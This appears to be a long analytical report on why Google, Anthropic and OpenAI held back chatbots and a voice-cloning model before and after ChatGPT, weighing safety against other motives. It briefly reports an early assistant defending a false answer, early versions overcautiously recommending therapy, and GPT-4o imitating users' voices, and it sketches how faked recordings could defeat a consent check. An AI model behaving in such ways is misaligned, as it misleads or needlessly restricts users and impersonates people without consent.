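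### The engineers who left

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who wanted Google to release a chatbot, have a different view of its caution. De Freitas co-wrote both papers. Shazeer co-wrote the second and was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. According to NBC Chicago, they left Google in 2021 after it reportedly rejected their attempts to push a chatbot forward. They founded Character.AI, whose users create chatbots and talk to them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's executives had refused to release Meena over concerns about safety and fairness, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

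As founders of a start-up, both men stood to benefit if investors and recruits believed that Google had a great product and was too timid to sell it. They returned to Google in August 2024, under the $2.7 billion deal in that headline, and have since had a reason not to embarrass their employer.

Neither interest gives them much reason to invent the part about safety and fairness. Founders who want to embarrass a former employer could more easily blame bureaucracy or a wish to protect advertising. If the Journal's account is right, Google's executives privately gave people who disagreed with them and knew the model well the same reason that appeared in the January 2020 post. That makes it less likely that Google invented the public reason for publicity. It doesn't show that the reason was decisive, because an executive who worries about advertising can still tell an engineer that the problem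 is safety.

Their departure also limited how much harm Google could prevent by waiting. Google could withhold Meena's weights, but people who knew how to build such a system could now do so elsewhere. Their new company, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

### From ChatGPT to Bard in ten weeks

Google's caution ended quickly after ChatGPT's launch. Pichai later confirmed the intense pressure inside the company, which the press had called a "code red", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google first gave a limited group of testers a version of Bard based on a smaller LaMDA, then began opening Bard to the public in March 2023.

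The speed is strong evidence that Google already had a working chatbot. Pretraining the largest LaMDA had taken 57.7 days, so a company starting from nothing on the day of ChatGPT's release would have had about ten days left for all other work. Together with the papers and the trials, this makes it almost certain that the withheld model existed.

It is less clear whether Google could have served LaMDA to everyone. LaMDA generated 16 candidate replies for each one it sent, and could then query its search tool several times. Running it for billions of people would have been expensive, and Google's choice of a smaller version for Bard suggests that cost mattered. But Google had its own chips and data centers, so it could certainly have offered Meena or LaMDA to some of the public earlier.

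The ten weeks are harder to interpret as evidence of motive. The less flattering reading is that safety was never decisive. If LaMDA was too unsafe for open conversation in November, Google had little time to make it safe by February, and the competition had changed more than anything else. Google's announcement of Bard did not include a safety score on the prompts used for LaMDA, which would have helped to show whether Google had improved the model or lowered its standard.

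The more flattering reading is that Google's values stayed the same while the benefit of waiting shrank. A company that sincerely weighs public harm against its own gain considers how much harm its release would add. Once anyone can use ChatGPT to write spam, a second chatbot adds less. Waiting also puts the company further behind, since its rival gains users and experience every week. A company could therefore take safety seriously and still decide to release.

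This defense works for misuse, because a spammer turned away by Google could go to OpenAI. It works less well for the danger Pichai and Dean had described to their staff, that people would believe false answers because they came from Google, since ChatGPT's release did nothing to protect those people. The release did lower the risk to Google's reputation, because millions of users were learning that chatbots make things up and would be less shocked when Google's did. Reputation is therefore the reason Google gave that best fits the timing.

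Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts at even odds that safety was decisive, and that Google would have reversed within ten weeks with probability 0.6 if it was and 0.9 if some other reason was. The reversal then lowers the chance that safety was decisive from 50% to 40%. If the main danger was false answers that people would trust, the 0.6 should be lower, because a company that cared most about that danger should have been slower to follow a rival. Lowering it to 0.3 brings the chance down to 25%.

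Google's earlier steps make its reversal less dramatic than the ten weeks suggest. The company was already testing LaMDA with the public in the summer of 2022 and might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway. If so, ChatGPT only brought the date forward.

The risk to reputation proved real when Google's promotional material showed Bard making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) described the "demoralizing" demo and a meeting in March at which employees pressed Pichai about the company's plans. By then, Google was presenting Bard to employees as a companion distinct from search, which would also help keep Bard's mistakes from damaging trust in search results.

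### What Google's leaders said later

Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin have since given first-hand accounts, and they don't entirely agree.

In October 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line". NDTV quotes him as saying that Google hadn't got it to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". This standard of acceptability depends on the public's expectations as well as on the model, and ChatGPT could change those expectations even if Google didn't improve LaMDA.

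Brin was harsher in a talk at Stanford in December 2025, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said that Google had "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in AI after its researchers published the transformer design in 2017. He added that it had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Saying dumb things is a much milder fault than being dangerous. Brin's criticism of his own company is more credible than praise would be. But he had given up his executive role in December 2019, a month before Google announced Meena, so he may not have known exactly why his colleagues refused a release.

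Pichai gave the fullest account in April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said Google had restricted LaMDA in the Test Kitchen because the company had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model toward replies people rate highly. He called the version he saw "a lot more toxic" and said Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He also said Google's experience with search had perhaps given it a higher bar for quality.

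Pichai's account is plausible despite LaMDA's safety score of 95.2%, because that score belongs to a system that filtered its own replies, and he may have seen an earlier or less filtered one. The largest model before fine-tuning gave unsafe replies to 12% of the test prompts, two and a half times as many as the finished system. However, he gave his account more than three years after Bard, in an interview partly about Google's comeback, and he was the chief executive who had made the decision. A launch review from 2020 or 2021, with test results and the name of whoever blocked the launch, would be stronger evidence than all three recollections.

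Pichai also offered an explanation other than restraint. He thought OpenAI had seen a clearer jump in its models' abilities through their use in programming, and that this was perhaps "a signal we were missing". If he is right, Google waited partly because it did not realize how much people would want the chatbot it already had.

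## The early Claude that Anthropic says it held back in 2022

Anthropic says it had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. Unlike Google, which announced its chatbots before holding them back, Anthropic first said so publicly in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been vice president for research at OpenAI until he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020. They founded Anthropic in early 2021.

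Amodei says Anthropic held Claude back mainly because he feared that releasing it would set off a race among AI companies. OpenAI and Google gave different reasons for holding back their models. Outsiders can test a chatbot for toxic replies or false statements, but no test of Claude could show how competitors would have reacted to its release.

### Anthropic's account from 2023 to 2026

The first statement is two sentences in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an essay on the company's strategy dated March 8, 2023. Anthropic wrote that the first version of Claude dated from spring 2022, and that it had chosen to use that version for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The two sentences are in a passage about research that makes AI more capable, most of which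 Anthropic said it did not publish, to avoid speeding up progress. The passage therefore implies a worry about racing, but Anthropic did not describe who made the decision or what else they considered.

In its October 2023 report on costly signals, *Decoding Intentions*, CSET argued that Anthropic had shown it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, because it delayed Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was also on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her in an email, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation of the company. The New Yorker reported, according to The Decoder, that Altman set directors against each other to force Toner out.

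The board fired Altman that November, and he returned within five days. Toner later said that the conflict had reached a crisis after the paper (Fortune, 2024), but that the directors acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. The quarrel probably made Anthropic's delay better known, but it didn't test Anthropic's account. Altman's reported complaint was about damage to OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether he thought Anthropic had a model ready to release.

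*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile based on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, gives the fullest account. It reports that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 and that the team was in awe of it. According to the profile, Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing because he worried about the consequences of a release and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

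By February 2026 Amodei was less hesitant. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. He added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, that the world had probably "gained a few months", and that the decision had been "very commercially expensive". The decision is public and well documented, as he said, but all the public statements about it date from after ChatGPT's release.

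### When the model was ready, and what ended the wait

The dates don't quite match. If Claude was ready in the spring, Anthropic held it for at least five months before ChatGPT's release. Perrigo puts the decision to hold it back in late August, about three months before ChatGPT. Both could be right, because Anthropic was training a series of assistants in 2022. It may have had a first version in the spring and a much better one by the end of the summer. In that case, it is unclear whether Anthropic decided once, in August, or had already considered and rejected a release in the spring.

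The reasons given for the delay differ more than the dates do. A company can want both to run more tests and to avoid a race, so the reasons are compatible, but each implies a different condition for ending the wait.

| Reason for waiting | Where Anthropic or Amodei gave it | What should have ended the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Using Claude for safety research | Anthropic, 2023 | Enough staff and computing power to do research and serve customers |
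| More safety testing | Perrigo, 2024 | Satisfactory test results |
| Avoiding a race | Implied in 2023, explicit in 2024 and 2026 | Another company's release |

OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude. By January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, selected outsiders were using Claude through the workplace chat service Slack. They began posting about it when an embargo on media coverage ended, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations*. In its March essay, Anthropic attributed the change to a smaller gap between Claude and public systems, and did not mention any test that Claude had passed. Amodei said more bluntly in 2026 that once someone else had started the arms race, Anthropic could release its model.

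A quick release after ChatGPT counted against Google's stated reasons, because ChatGPT did nothing to make Google's answers more accurate. It fits Anthropic's stated reason well, because Anthropic said it didn't want to start a race, and ChatGPT had already started one. But it fits equally well with a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic didn't realize millions of people wanted a chatbot until ChatGPT showed it.

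### The April 2022 paper

The best evidence from before ChatGPT is a paper that Anthropic published in April 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than Google's LaMDA. Amodei and Jack Clark were among the paper's many authors.

The method had three steps. First, paid workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Second, the researchers trained a preference model, which gives each reply a score, to predict these choices. The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

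chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time. Third, they trained the assistant to write replies that score well.

Anthropic then put the improved assistants in front of the workers, collected new comparisons and trained again.

| Models the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
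|---|---|---|
| An early assistant, trained to imitate a model that had been shown sample dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same assistant, usually writing 16 replies and sending the one with the best score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained on the scores, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons along with the paper and promised to publish the red-teaming ones later. It did not publish the assistant.

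To test the assistant, the researchers hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal helper. They had the assistant answer the same prompts 17 times each and used the reply that their own preference model ranked as the median. Workers preferred the assistant's reply to the writer's about 57% of the time. A version trained only to be helpful won 51% of its comparisons.

Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", and the researchers expected the assistant to do much worse than a skilled human helper in real work. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the assistant said yes and then gave a clever defense of its answer.

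Even so, the paper is strong evidence that Anthropic had a capable general-purpose assistant more than seven months before ChatGPT. It describes how the model was built in enough detail for other researchers to criticize, and Anthropic had no reason in April 2022 to invent support for a claim it would make in March 2023. The main text never uses the name Claude, so identifying the assistant as the first Claude, or a close ancestor, is an inference from the date and the company.

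The paper also shows that a small group of paid workers outside Anthropic was already using the assistant through a chat window. At an early stage, about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. One of Anthropic's researchers also tried using the assistant to fix an engineering problem. So the company could serve the model to a few dozen people, far fewer than a public release would reach.

The paper does not mention a plan to release the assistant or a choice to withhold it. The nearest passage comes at the end, where the researchers wrote that "how and when to deploy these systems poses more challenging questions" than making them safer. This is useful evidence of hesitation before ChatGPT, but they went on to worry that such models might change culture in unpredictable ways, not about a race between companies.

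Parts of the paper fit Amodei's other reason, the need for more safety testing. The researchers had mostly studied how the assistant behaved on average, and said its worst behavior should be studied next. Earlier versions had been so cautious that they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. But a developer would need to work on an assistant with these faults whether it feared harm or only wanted satisfied customers.

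Anthropic could have feared a race and still published a method for building assistants. Google and OpenAI had already published similar methods, so Anthropic's main competitors learned little from the paper. A technical paper also doesn't attract the public and investors the way a free chatbot does, so publishing the paper but withholding the chatbot makes sense if Anthropic thought public excitement drives the race.

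A second paper supports the claim that Anthropic used its assistants for research. *Constitutional AI* (2022) appeared in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT. It describes a way to train a harmless assistant from one that people had trained only to be helpful, with an AI model supplying much of the feedback. It builds on the methods and data from April. Anthropic can't have done that work in two weeks, so it must have been using its assistants for research before ChatGPT came out. This matches what it later said it had chosen to do, but a research company would have been doing such work anyway.

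### A company without a product

Anthropic may have held Claude back partly because it was not yet a commercial business. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the co-founder Ben Mann recalled that he had set up the product team and persuaded his colleagues that Anthropic should sell something as well as do research. He did not say when this happened. If they were still debating this in the summer of 2022, Anthropic might have kept even a harmless Claude inside the company, and fear of a race would not have been the decisive reason.

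The two explanations are hard to separate. Mann and his colleagues had left OpenAI because they felt safety was not its top priority, and he said they initially expected to have to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of the field. Some staff who resisted a product may have thought products would speed up a race, while others may just have preferred research. Messages from the internal argument would show how many gave each reason.

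Lack of staff is a weaker explanation. Anthropic had outsiders testing Claude within about six weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it did not need a large product team to offer limited access. It could presumably have done the same in September.

Computing power would have limited the size of a launch more than it would have prevented one. The assistant in the April paper had less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling to businesses, so each reply should have been cheaper to produce. The size of the summer model is unknown. Anthropic was not desperately short of money either, having raised more than $700 million by January 2023. It could probably have sold access to businesses or opened a waiting list. It is much more doubtful that a company of 50 people could have handled the million users that ChatGPT attracted in five days.

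### The dispute over "second-best" models

Anthropic may have held Claude back because of a general rule that had little to do with Claude's particular abilities. Several people who dealt with the company in its early years remember being told that it would build the most powerful models it could for research, but release only models no better than what competitors already offered. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood this to be an explicit policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that left him with the same impression, that Anthropic would give the public its second-best models and wait for someone else to move first.

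These recollections spread online after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. By some measures it was the most capable model then available to the public, so releasing it would have broken such a rule. Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise that had helped it attract investors and recruits.

Anthropic employees who joined the discussion denied that the company had made a promise. Some said it had treated the idea as a priority for a while but had never committed to it. One said that before joining, he had understood the strategy to be looser, with Anthropic thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing AI capabilities for the sake of safety research. Staff did not entirely agree about how common the stricter version had been in 2022. Nobody on either side has produced a written policy from that year.

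Whoever is right about the promise, the dispute gives Anthropic's account of 2022 some unexpected support. Critics who feel that Amodei misled them have no wish to improve his reputation for restraint. As Branwen remembers it, Amodei explained a month before ChatGPT that Anthropic would wait for others so as not to feed a race. This is the best evidence that he held this view at the time rather than coming up with it later.

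Branwen described the conversation publicly more than a year later, so the account is still not a contemporaneous record. Amodei also had a motive to talk this way whatever he intended, since several of Anthropic's early investors worried about catastrophic risks from AI. An email from October 2022 would remove the doubt about timing but not the one about motive.

A rule against going first would imply that Anthropic withheld Claude because it was ahead of competitors' models, even if Claude itself was fairly harmless. The rule would stop applying as soon as a competitor caught up, so it offers no assurance about what Anthropic would do with a model that was dangerous in itself.

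The company has since argued publicly that restraint by one developer achieves little in a race. In February 2026, the month of Amodei's podcast appearance, it dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training and withhold a system if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, who had led the April 2022 research, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The 2022 decision is consistent with this position, since Anthropic could still hope then that nobody would start a race, but the change shows how much the earlier restraint depended on that hope.

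### Whether waiting bought any time

Amodei's estimate that the world gained a few months is about right if Claude was ready in late August and its release would have had the same effect as ChatGPT's. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic's silence kept competitors from reacting to Claude, but a persistent rumor suggests that it didn't.

In an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 essay, one commenter wrote that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This account is a rumor, and the commenter did not name a witness.

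The Atlantic reported in November 2023, citing people who were at OpenAI, that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before its leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. This makes it plausible that competition with Anthropic affected the launch date. But OpenAI already had the underlying model, so it might have launched soon anyway, and the report doesn't show that anyone there had seen Claude at work.

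First-hand documents from OpenAI show concern about rivals, but not about Anthropic specifically. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, emailed the board about releasing a model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison quotes it. It concerns a different kind of product from ChatGPT, and the quoted passage doesn't mention Claude.

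If the rumor is true, how much of the claimed benefit would be left? That depends on what one compares the decision with. Suppose that Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022 and that this would have started the race at once. Waiting then postponed the race by three months, to the end of November, whatever had prompted OpenAI to act. Now suppose that OpenAI, had it never heard of Claude, would have launched ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In that case, building Claude and failing to keep it secret brought the race forward by four months compared with not building it. Withholding the model would still have been better than releasing it, but Anthropic's work as a whole would have hastened the race that Amodei wanted to avoid. (The March date is invented; nobody knows when OpenAI would otherwise have moved.)

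Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The comparison explains why waiting alone put Anthropic at a disadvantage. It also suggests that waiting alone could not have worked for long. Amodei has said he knew other companies could see the same potential, so he could reasonably expect to delay the race, but not to prevent it.

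### What waiting cost, and what the story earned

Perrigo judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. The loss fell first on Anthropic's owners, including its founders, staff and investors such as the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which had put in $500 million. People who would have found Claude useful in the autumn of 2022 also had to wait a few months for it.

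The size of the loss is less certain than Amodei makes it sound, because it depends on whether Claude would have succeeded as ChatGPT did. OpenAI was better known and had a large partner in Microsoft. Being first with a chatbot was also not enough by itself, since Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT and far fewer people remember that launch.

How much the decision shows about motive depends on what Amodei expected to lose in 2022, not on what he can now see he lost. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune. But OpenAI's own employees expected much less of ChatGPT. Some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023). Many of their colleagues didn't notice the launch. If the people releasing the most successful chatbot in history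 were so far off, Amodei probably didn't know he was giving up billions.

He may still have thought he was giving up a lot. To take invented figures, a 5% chance of a success worth $5 billion has an expected value of $250 million, a large sum for a company that had raised around $700 million. A founder who thought the chance was 0.1% would be giving up only $5 million. Holding the model back would be strong evidence of concern about safety in the first case and weak evidence in the second. Anthropic has not published any forecast it made at the time.

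Anthropic gained from the reputation it earned by withholding Claude, which CSET left out when it treated the lost revenue as a cost the company could not later recover. Perrigo reported in a widely read magazine that many people concerned with AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives because he had withheld Claude. Such credibility helps a company hire researchers and get a hearing from governments. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was on showing "that a safer technology makes more money". Mann also used the company's restraint to defend it when an interviewer raised the charge that it frightens people to get attention. He answered that Anthropic had held back a consumer version of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer.

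Anthropic probably did not withhold Claude to earn this credit. A company seeking publicity would have announced the decision in 2022, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but Anthropic kept quiet until March 2023. The story became worth telling only because ChatGPT was so successful. If ChatGPT had attracted only the 100,000 users that OpenAI's most optimistic employees expected, holding back Claude would have looked like a minor decision about a research tool, and outsiders might never have heard of it.

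## OpenAI's Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model kept to a few partners

Voice Engine turns text into speech and can imitate anyone from a 15-second recording. On March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, OpenAI announced that it would "preview but not widely release" this technology. By then, ChatGPT had been speaking with Voice Engine's voices for six months, and millions of people could already hear them. OpenAI held back only the model's voice cloning, whereas GPT-2, LaMDA and the early Claude were whole models that their developers kept from the public for a time.

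OpenAI has since begun selling voice cloning to approved business customers, so articles from early 2025 that describe it as unreleased are out of date.

### How it copies a voice

OpenAI described the method in June 2024, in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. It trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text. To copy a person's voice, the model needs a 15-second sample of their speech but no fine-tuning for that speaker. It then uses diffusion, starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result closely matches how that person would say the new text.

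OpenAI hired professional actors to record 15 seconds each for the preset voices it sells to developers. This surprised Willison, who wrote in a note under the same title that he had assumed these voices came from much larger samples and from fine-tuning. The model therefore does the same thing whether it speaks in a preset voice or a stranger's, so OpenAI's restriction was on whose recordings customers could use.

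### A model in wide use

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested it internally on public and private voice samples. It began choosing voice actors in May 2023, and that summer it began demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers. In September it gave ChatGPT's paying users a choice of five voices. In November it added six preset voices to its application programming interface (API), which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software.

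| Date | Who could use preset voices | Who could copy a voice from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Paying ChatGPT users | Spotify, in a pilot |
| November 2023 | Also developers, through the API | Spotify; a few other partners from late 2023 |
| March 2024 | As before | About 10 developers |
| December 2025 | As before, with newer models | "Eligible customers" |

The best evidence of OpenAI's reasons is its announcement of the ChatGPT voices, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). OpenAI warned there that malicious people could use the technology to "impersonate public figures or commit fraud", and said this was why it limited the technology to voice chat. It wrote this six months before the preview, when few people were asking it to justify the limit. But the announcement also named an exception, Spotify, which was already using the technology to translate podcasts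 into other languages in the hosts' own voices.

By March 2024 about 10 developers had access to Voice Engine, according to The Straits Times. One partner, Dimagi, used it to train community health workers in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for school. Another partner, HeyGen, translated videos for its own business customers, so the cloned voices reached many more companies than the partners themselves.

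OpenAI required the partners to obtain explicit, informed consent from each speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. It barred them from impersonating anyone without consent or legal right and from letting individual users create their own voices. It also watermarked the audio with an inaudible signal that identifies where a recording came from, and monitored how partners used the tool.

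### The plan to sell Custom Voices

OpenAI had planned to add Voice Engine to its API on March 7, 2024, under the name Custom Voices, according to TechCrunch reporting summarized in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). The first 100 developers to get access would have been those whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. OpenAI had also set prices.

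The main part of this report is well supported. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had told journalists at a briefing that month that it would admit up to 100 developers through an application process. A spokesperson then confirmed that the company had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The exact launch date and the prices come from TechCrunch's account.

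OpenAI also applied for a trademark on the name Voice Engine just over a week before the announcement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). The planned launch date had already passed, so OpenAI probably still expected to sell the technology eventually.

This abandoned plan makes OpenAI's claim of restraint easier to check than Google's or Anthropic's. Outsiders know that OpenAI was ready to sell voice cloning to 100 developers and then chose not to, whereas they can only guess whether Google would have released Meena if it had been harmless.

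It is less clear why OpenAI changed its plan during March. OpenAI stressed that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year", and in January a fake call in President Biden's voice had told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primaries. But OpenAI knew about the election, and presumably about the call, before March 7, so neither explains the change. The feedback could, but OpenAI's announcement did not name the people who gave it or repeat what they said.

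### What OpenAI offers in late 2026

In March 2025, a year after the preview, OpenAI still limited its new speech models to preset voices, but wrote in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own. On December 15, 2025, OpenAI listed custom voices for eligible customers in its *Changelog*. A week later, Salama wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) that companies could use them to give customer support agents and brand avatars a distinctive voice, and that OpenAI limited access to ensure safe use. OpenAI is now selling the function it held back in 2024, but on newer models and without the Voice Engine name.

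In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with two safeguards, a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people.

OpenAI's current guide to custom voices describes a check that the speaker has consented. Customers must apply through the sales team, then upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement and a separate sample of the same voice, up to 60 seconds long. The system rejects consent recordings that depart from the script, and each organization can create at most 20 custom voices. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list, though OpenAI could still be using one.

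Someone could, in principle, defeat the consent check by using another company's cloning tool to fake a recording of the victim reading the sentence. Screening customers therefore still matters, but the guide doesn't explain what makes a customer eligible.

Since October 16, 2026, any API customer has also been able to create a voice by describing it in words, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. This requires no recording or consent. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person, and its *Service terms* (2026) forbid reproducing anyone's voice this way without express consent. How well this rule works depends on how closely a description can match a real person's voice. An outside tester could check by describing the accent, pitch and texture of a well-known voice without naming its owner, then asking listeners whom they hear.

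OpenAI has also had to block voice cloning in models it didn't build for that purpose. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, can produce speech directly, and in testing it sometimes imitated the user's voice, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024). OpenAI added measures to prevent this and limited the model to preset voices. Withholding a function can therefore take more ongoing work than withholding a whole model, because each new model may develop the function without being built for it.

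### Whether restraint by one company could reduce fraud

Other companies were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI held it back. OpenAI's speech model was competing with startups such as ElevenLabs by September 2023, as The Decoder noted, and Willison had made good clones with ElevenLabs from short clips. By 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was letting customers upload a sample and use the voice immediately. A fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could simply go elsewhere, so the benefit of OpenAI's restraint depends on how many people would not bother:

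abuse prevented = abuse that would have used OpenAI's tool × share of abusers who would not switch to another

A company that restricts access to its voice-cloning model can prevent a lot of casual abuse, even if it hardly affects organized crime. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 professional fraudsters would have used OpenAI's tool, and 95% of them use a rival's instead. OpenAI then stops 50 of them by restricting access. Suppose also that a million ChatGPT users would have cloned an acquaintance's voice without permission, as a joke or to bully someone, and only 20% would look for another service. OpenAI then stops 800,000 of them.

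The main reply to the argument from substitutes is that ChatGPT puts a tool in front of people who would never seek out a specialist service. BGR argued in 2025 that ordinary users would abuse a cloning feature in ChatGPT the way many had abused its new image generator. The possible audience has grown since then. ChatGPT's voice feature had 150 million weekly users by July 2026, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026).

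The reply is a good reason to keep cloning out of ChatGPT, but a weaker one for the decision of March 2024. OpenAI had planned to admit 100 developers of its own choosing, and few criminals or pranksters would probably have been among them. The cut to about 10 mattered mainly if admitting the 100 was a first step toward selling to everyone. The prices and the trademark application suggest that it was.

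A low price could also have increased abuse. TechCrunch estimated that OpenAI would charge about $1 per hour of speech, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. ElevenLabs charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters, or roughly two hours of speech, which is $5.50 an hour. A two-minute call to a victim's grandmother would cost about 3 cents at OpenAI's price and 18 cents at ElevenLabs's, a difference that would not deter anyone. But 100,000 automated calls of that length would cost about $3,300 or $18,000, and the higher price might deter a small political group.

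OpenAI also meant the preview as a warning. It urged banks to stop using voice recognition to secure accounts, and called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive audio, and better ways to trace where a recording came from. Rival tools strengthen the case for this warning, because a bank that relies on voice recognition is vulnerable whichever company's tool a thief uses. But OpenAI could have given the same warning while selling the tool. Holding it back also gave banks little extra time to prepare, since thieves could already buy good voice clones from other companies.

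OpenAI later contributed to one of these aims itself. In July 2026 it added a watermark called SynthID to audio from its new voice models and extended a public verification tool to detect it (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The tool looks for signs that audio came from OpenAI. If it finds none, the recording may be genuine or may come from another company's model, so a worried relative or bank clerk learns little.

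### Legal risk, quality and low priority

OpenAI was already selling preset voices from the same model, so a good explanation for withholding voice cloning has to apply to cloning but not to the presets. This weakens some of the usual explanations other than safety. High running costs would have been a reason to withhold the presets too, as would doubts about the recordings used in training, which Slator called a touchy subject for OpenAI.

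Quality partly meets that test. Jeff Harris, a product lead at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that the model produced "a human-calibre voice", but only with the right audio set-up, which a professional actor in a studio provides more reliably than a customer with a laptop. Even in 2026, OpenAI advises customers to record in a quiet room, seven or eight inches from a professional microphone. Salama wrote that the models of December 2025 copied samples more faithfully than earlier ones, so the delay may have meant fewer disappointed customers. But OpenAI had thought the 2024 version good enough to set a price for it.

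Legal risk is a more serious alternative to the safety explanation, because people whose voices are cloned may not have consented, as hired voice actors have. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson demanded that it remove a ChatGPT voice that she thought sounded too much like hers, according to The Star's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* (2024). Her complaint came too late to explain the March decision, but it could have made OpenAI slower to reverse it. Legal risk also seems to matter to xAI, which offers custom voices throughout the United States except in Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their voiceprints without consent.

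OpenAI also shows concern about lawsuits in its terms for voices made from descriptions. It excludes these voices from its usual promise to cover customers against certain legal claims, which shifts some of the legal risk to customers but does not make a fake voice any less convincing.

Low commercial priority is a poor explanation for OpenAI holding back Voice Engine in March 2024, when it had a launch plan and was about to apply for a trademark. It is a better explanation for the following year. By June 2024 OpenAI was describing GPT-4o as capable of interactions that Voice Engine could not provide, so its staff may have had little reason to finish a product based on the older model. OpenAI released custom voices when it was courting businesses that wanted voice agents for customer support. By July 2026 it hoped that voice would become people's main way of using computers, according to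 Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

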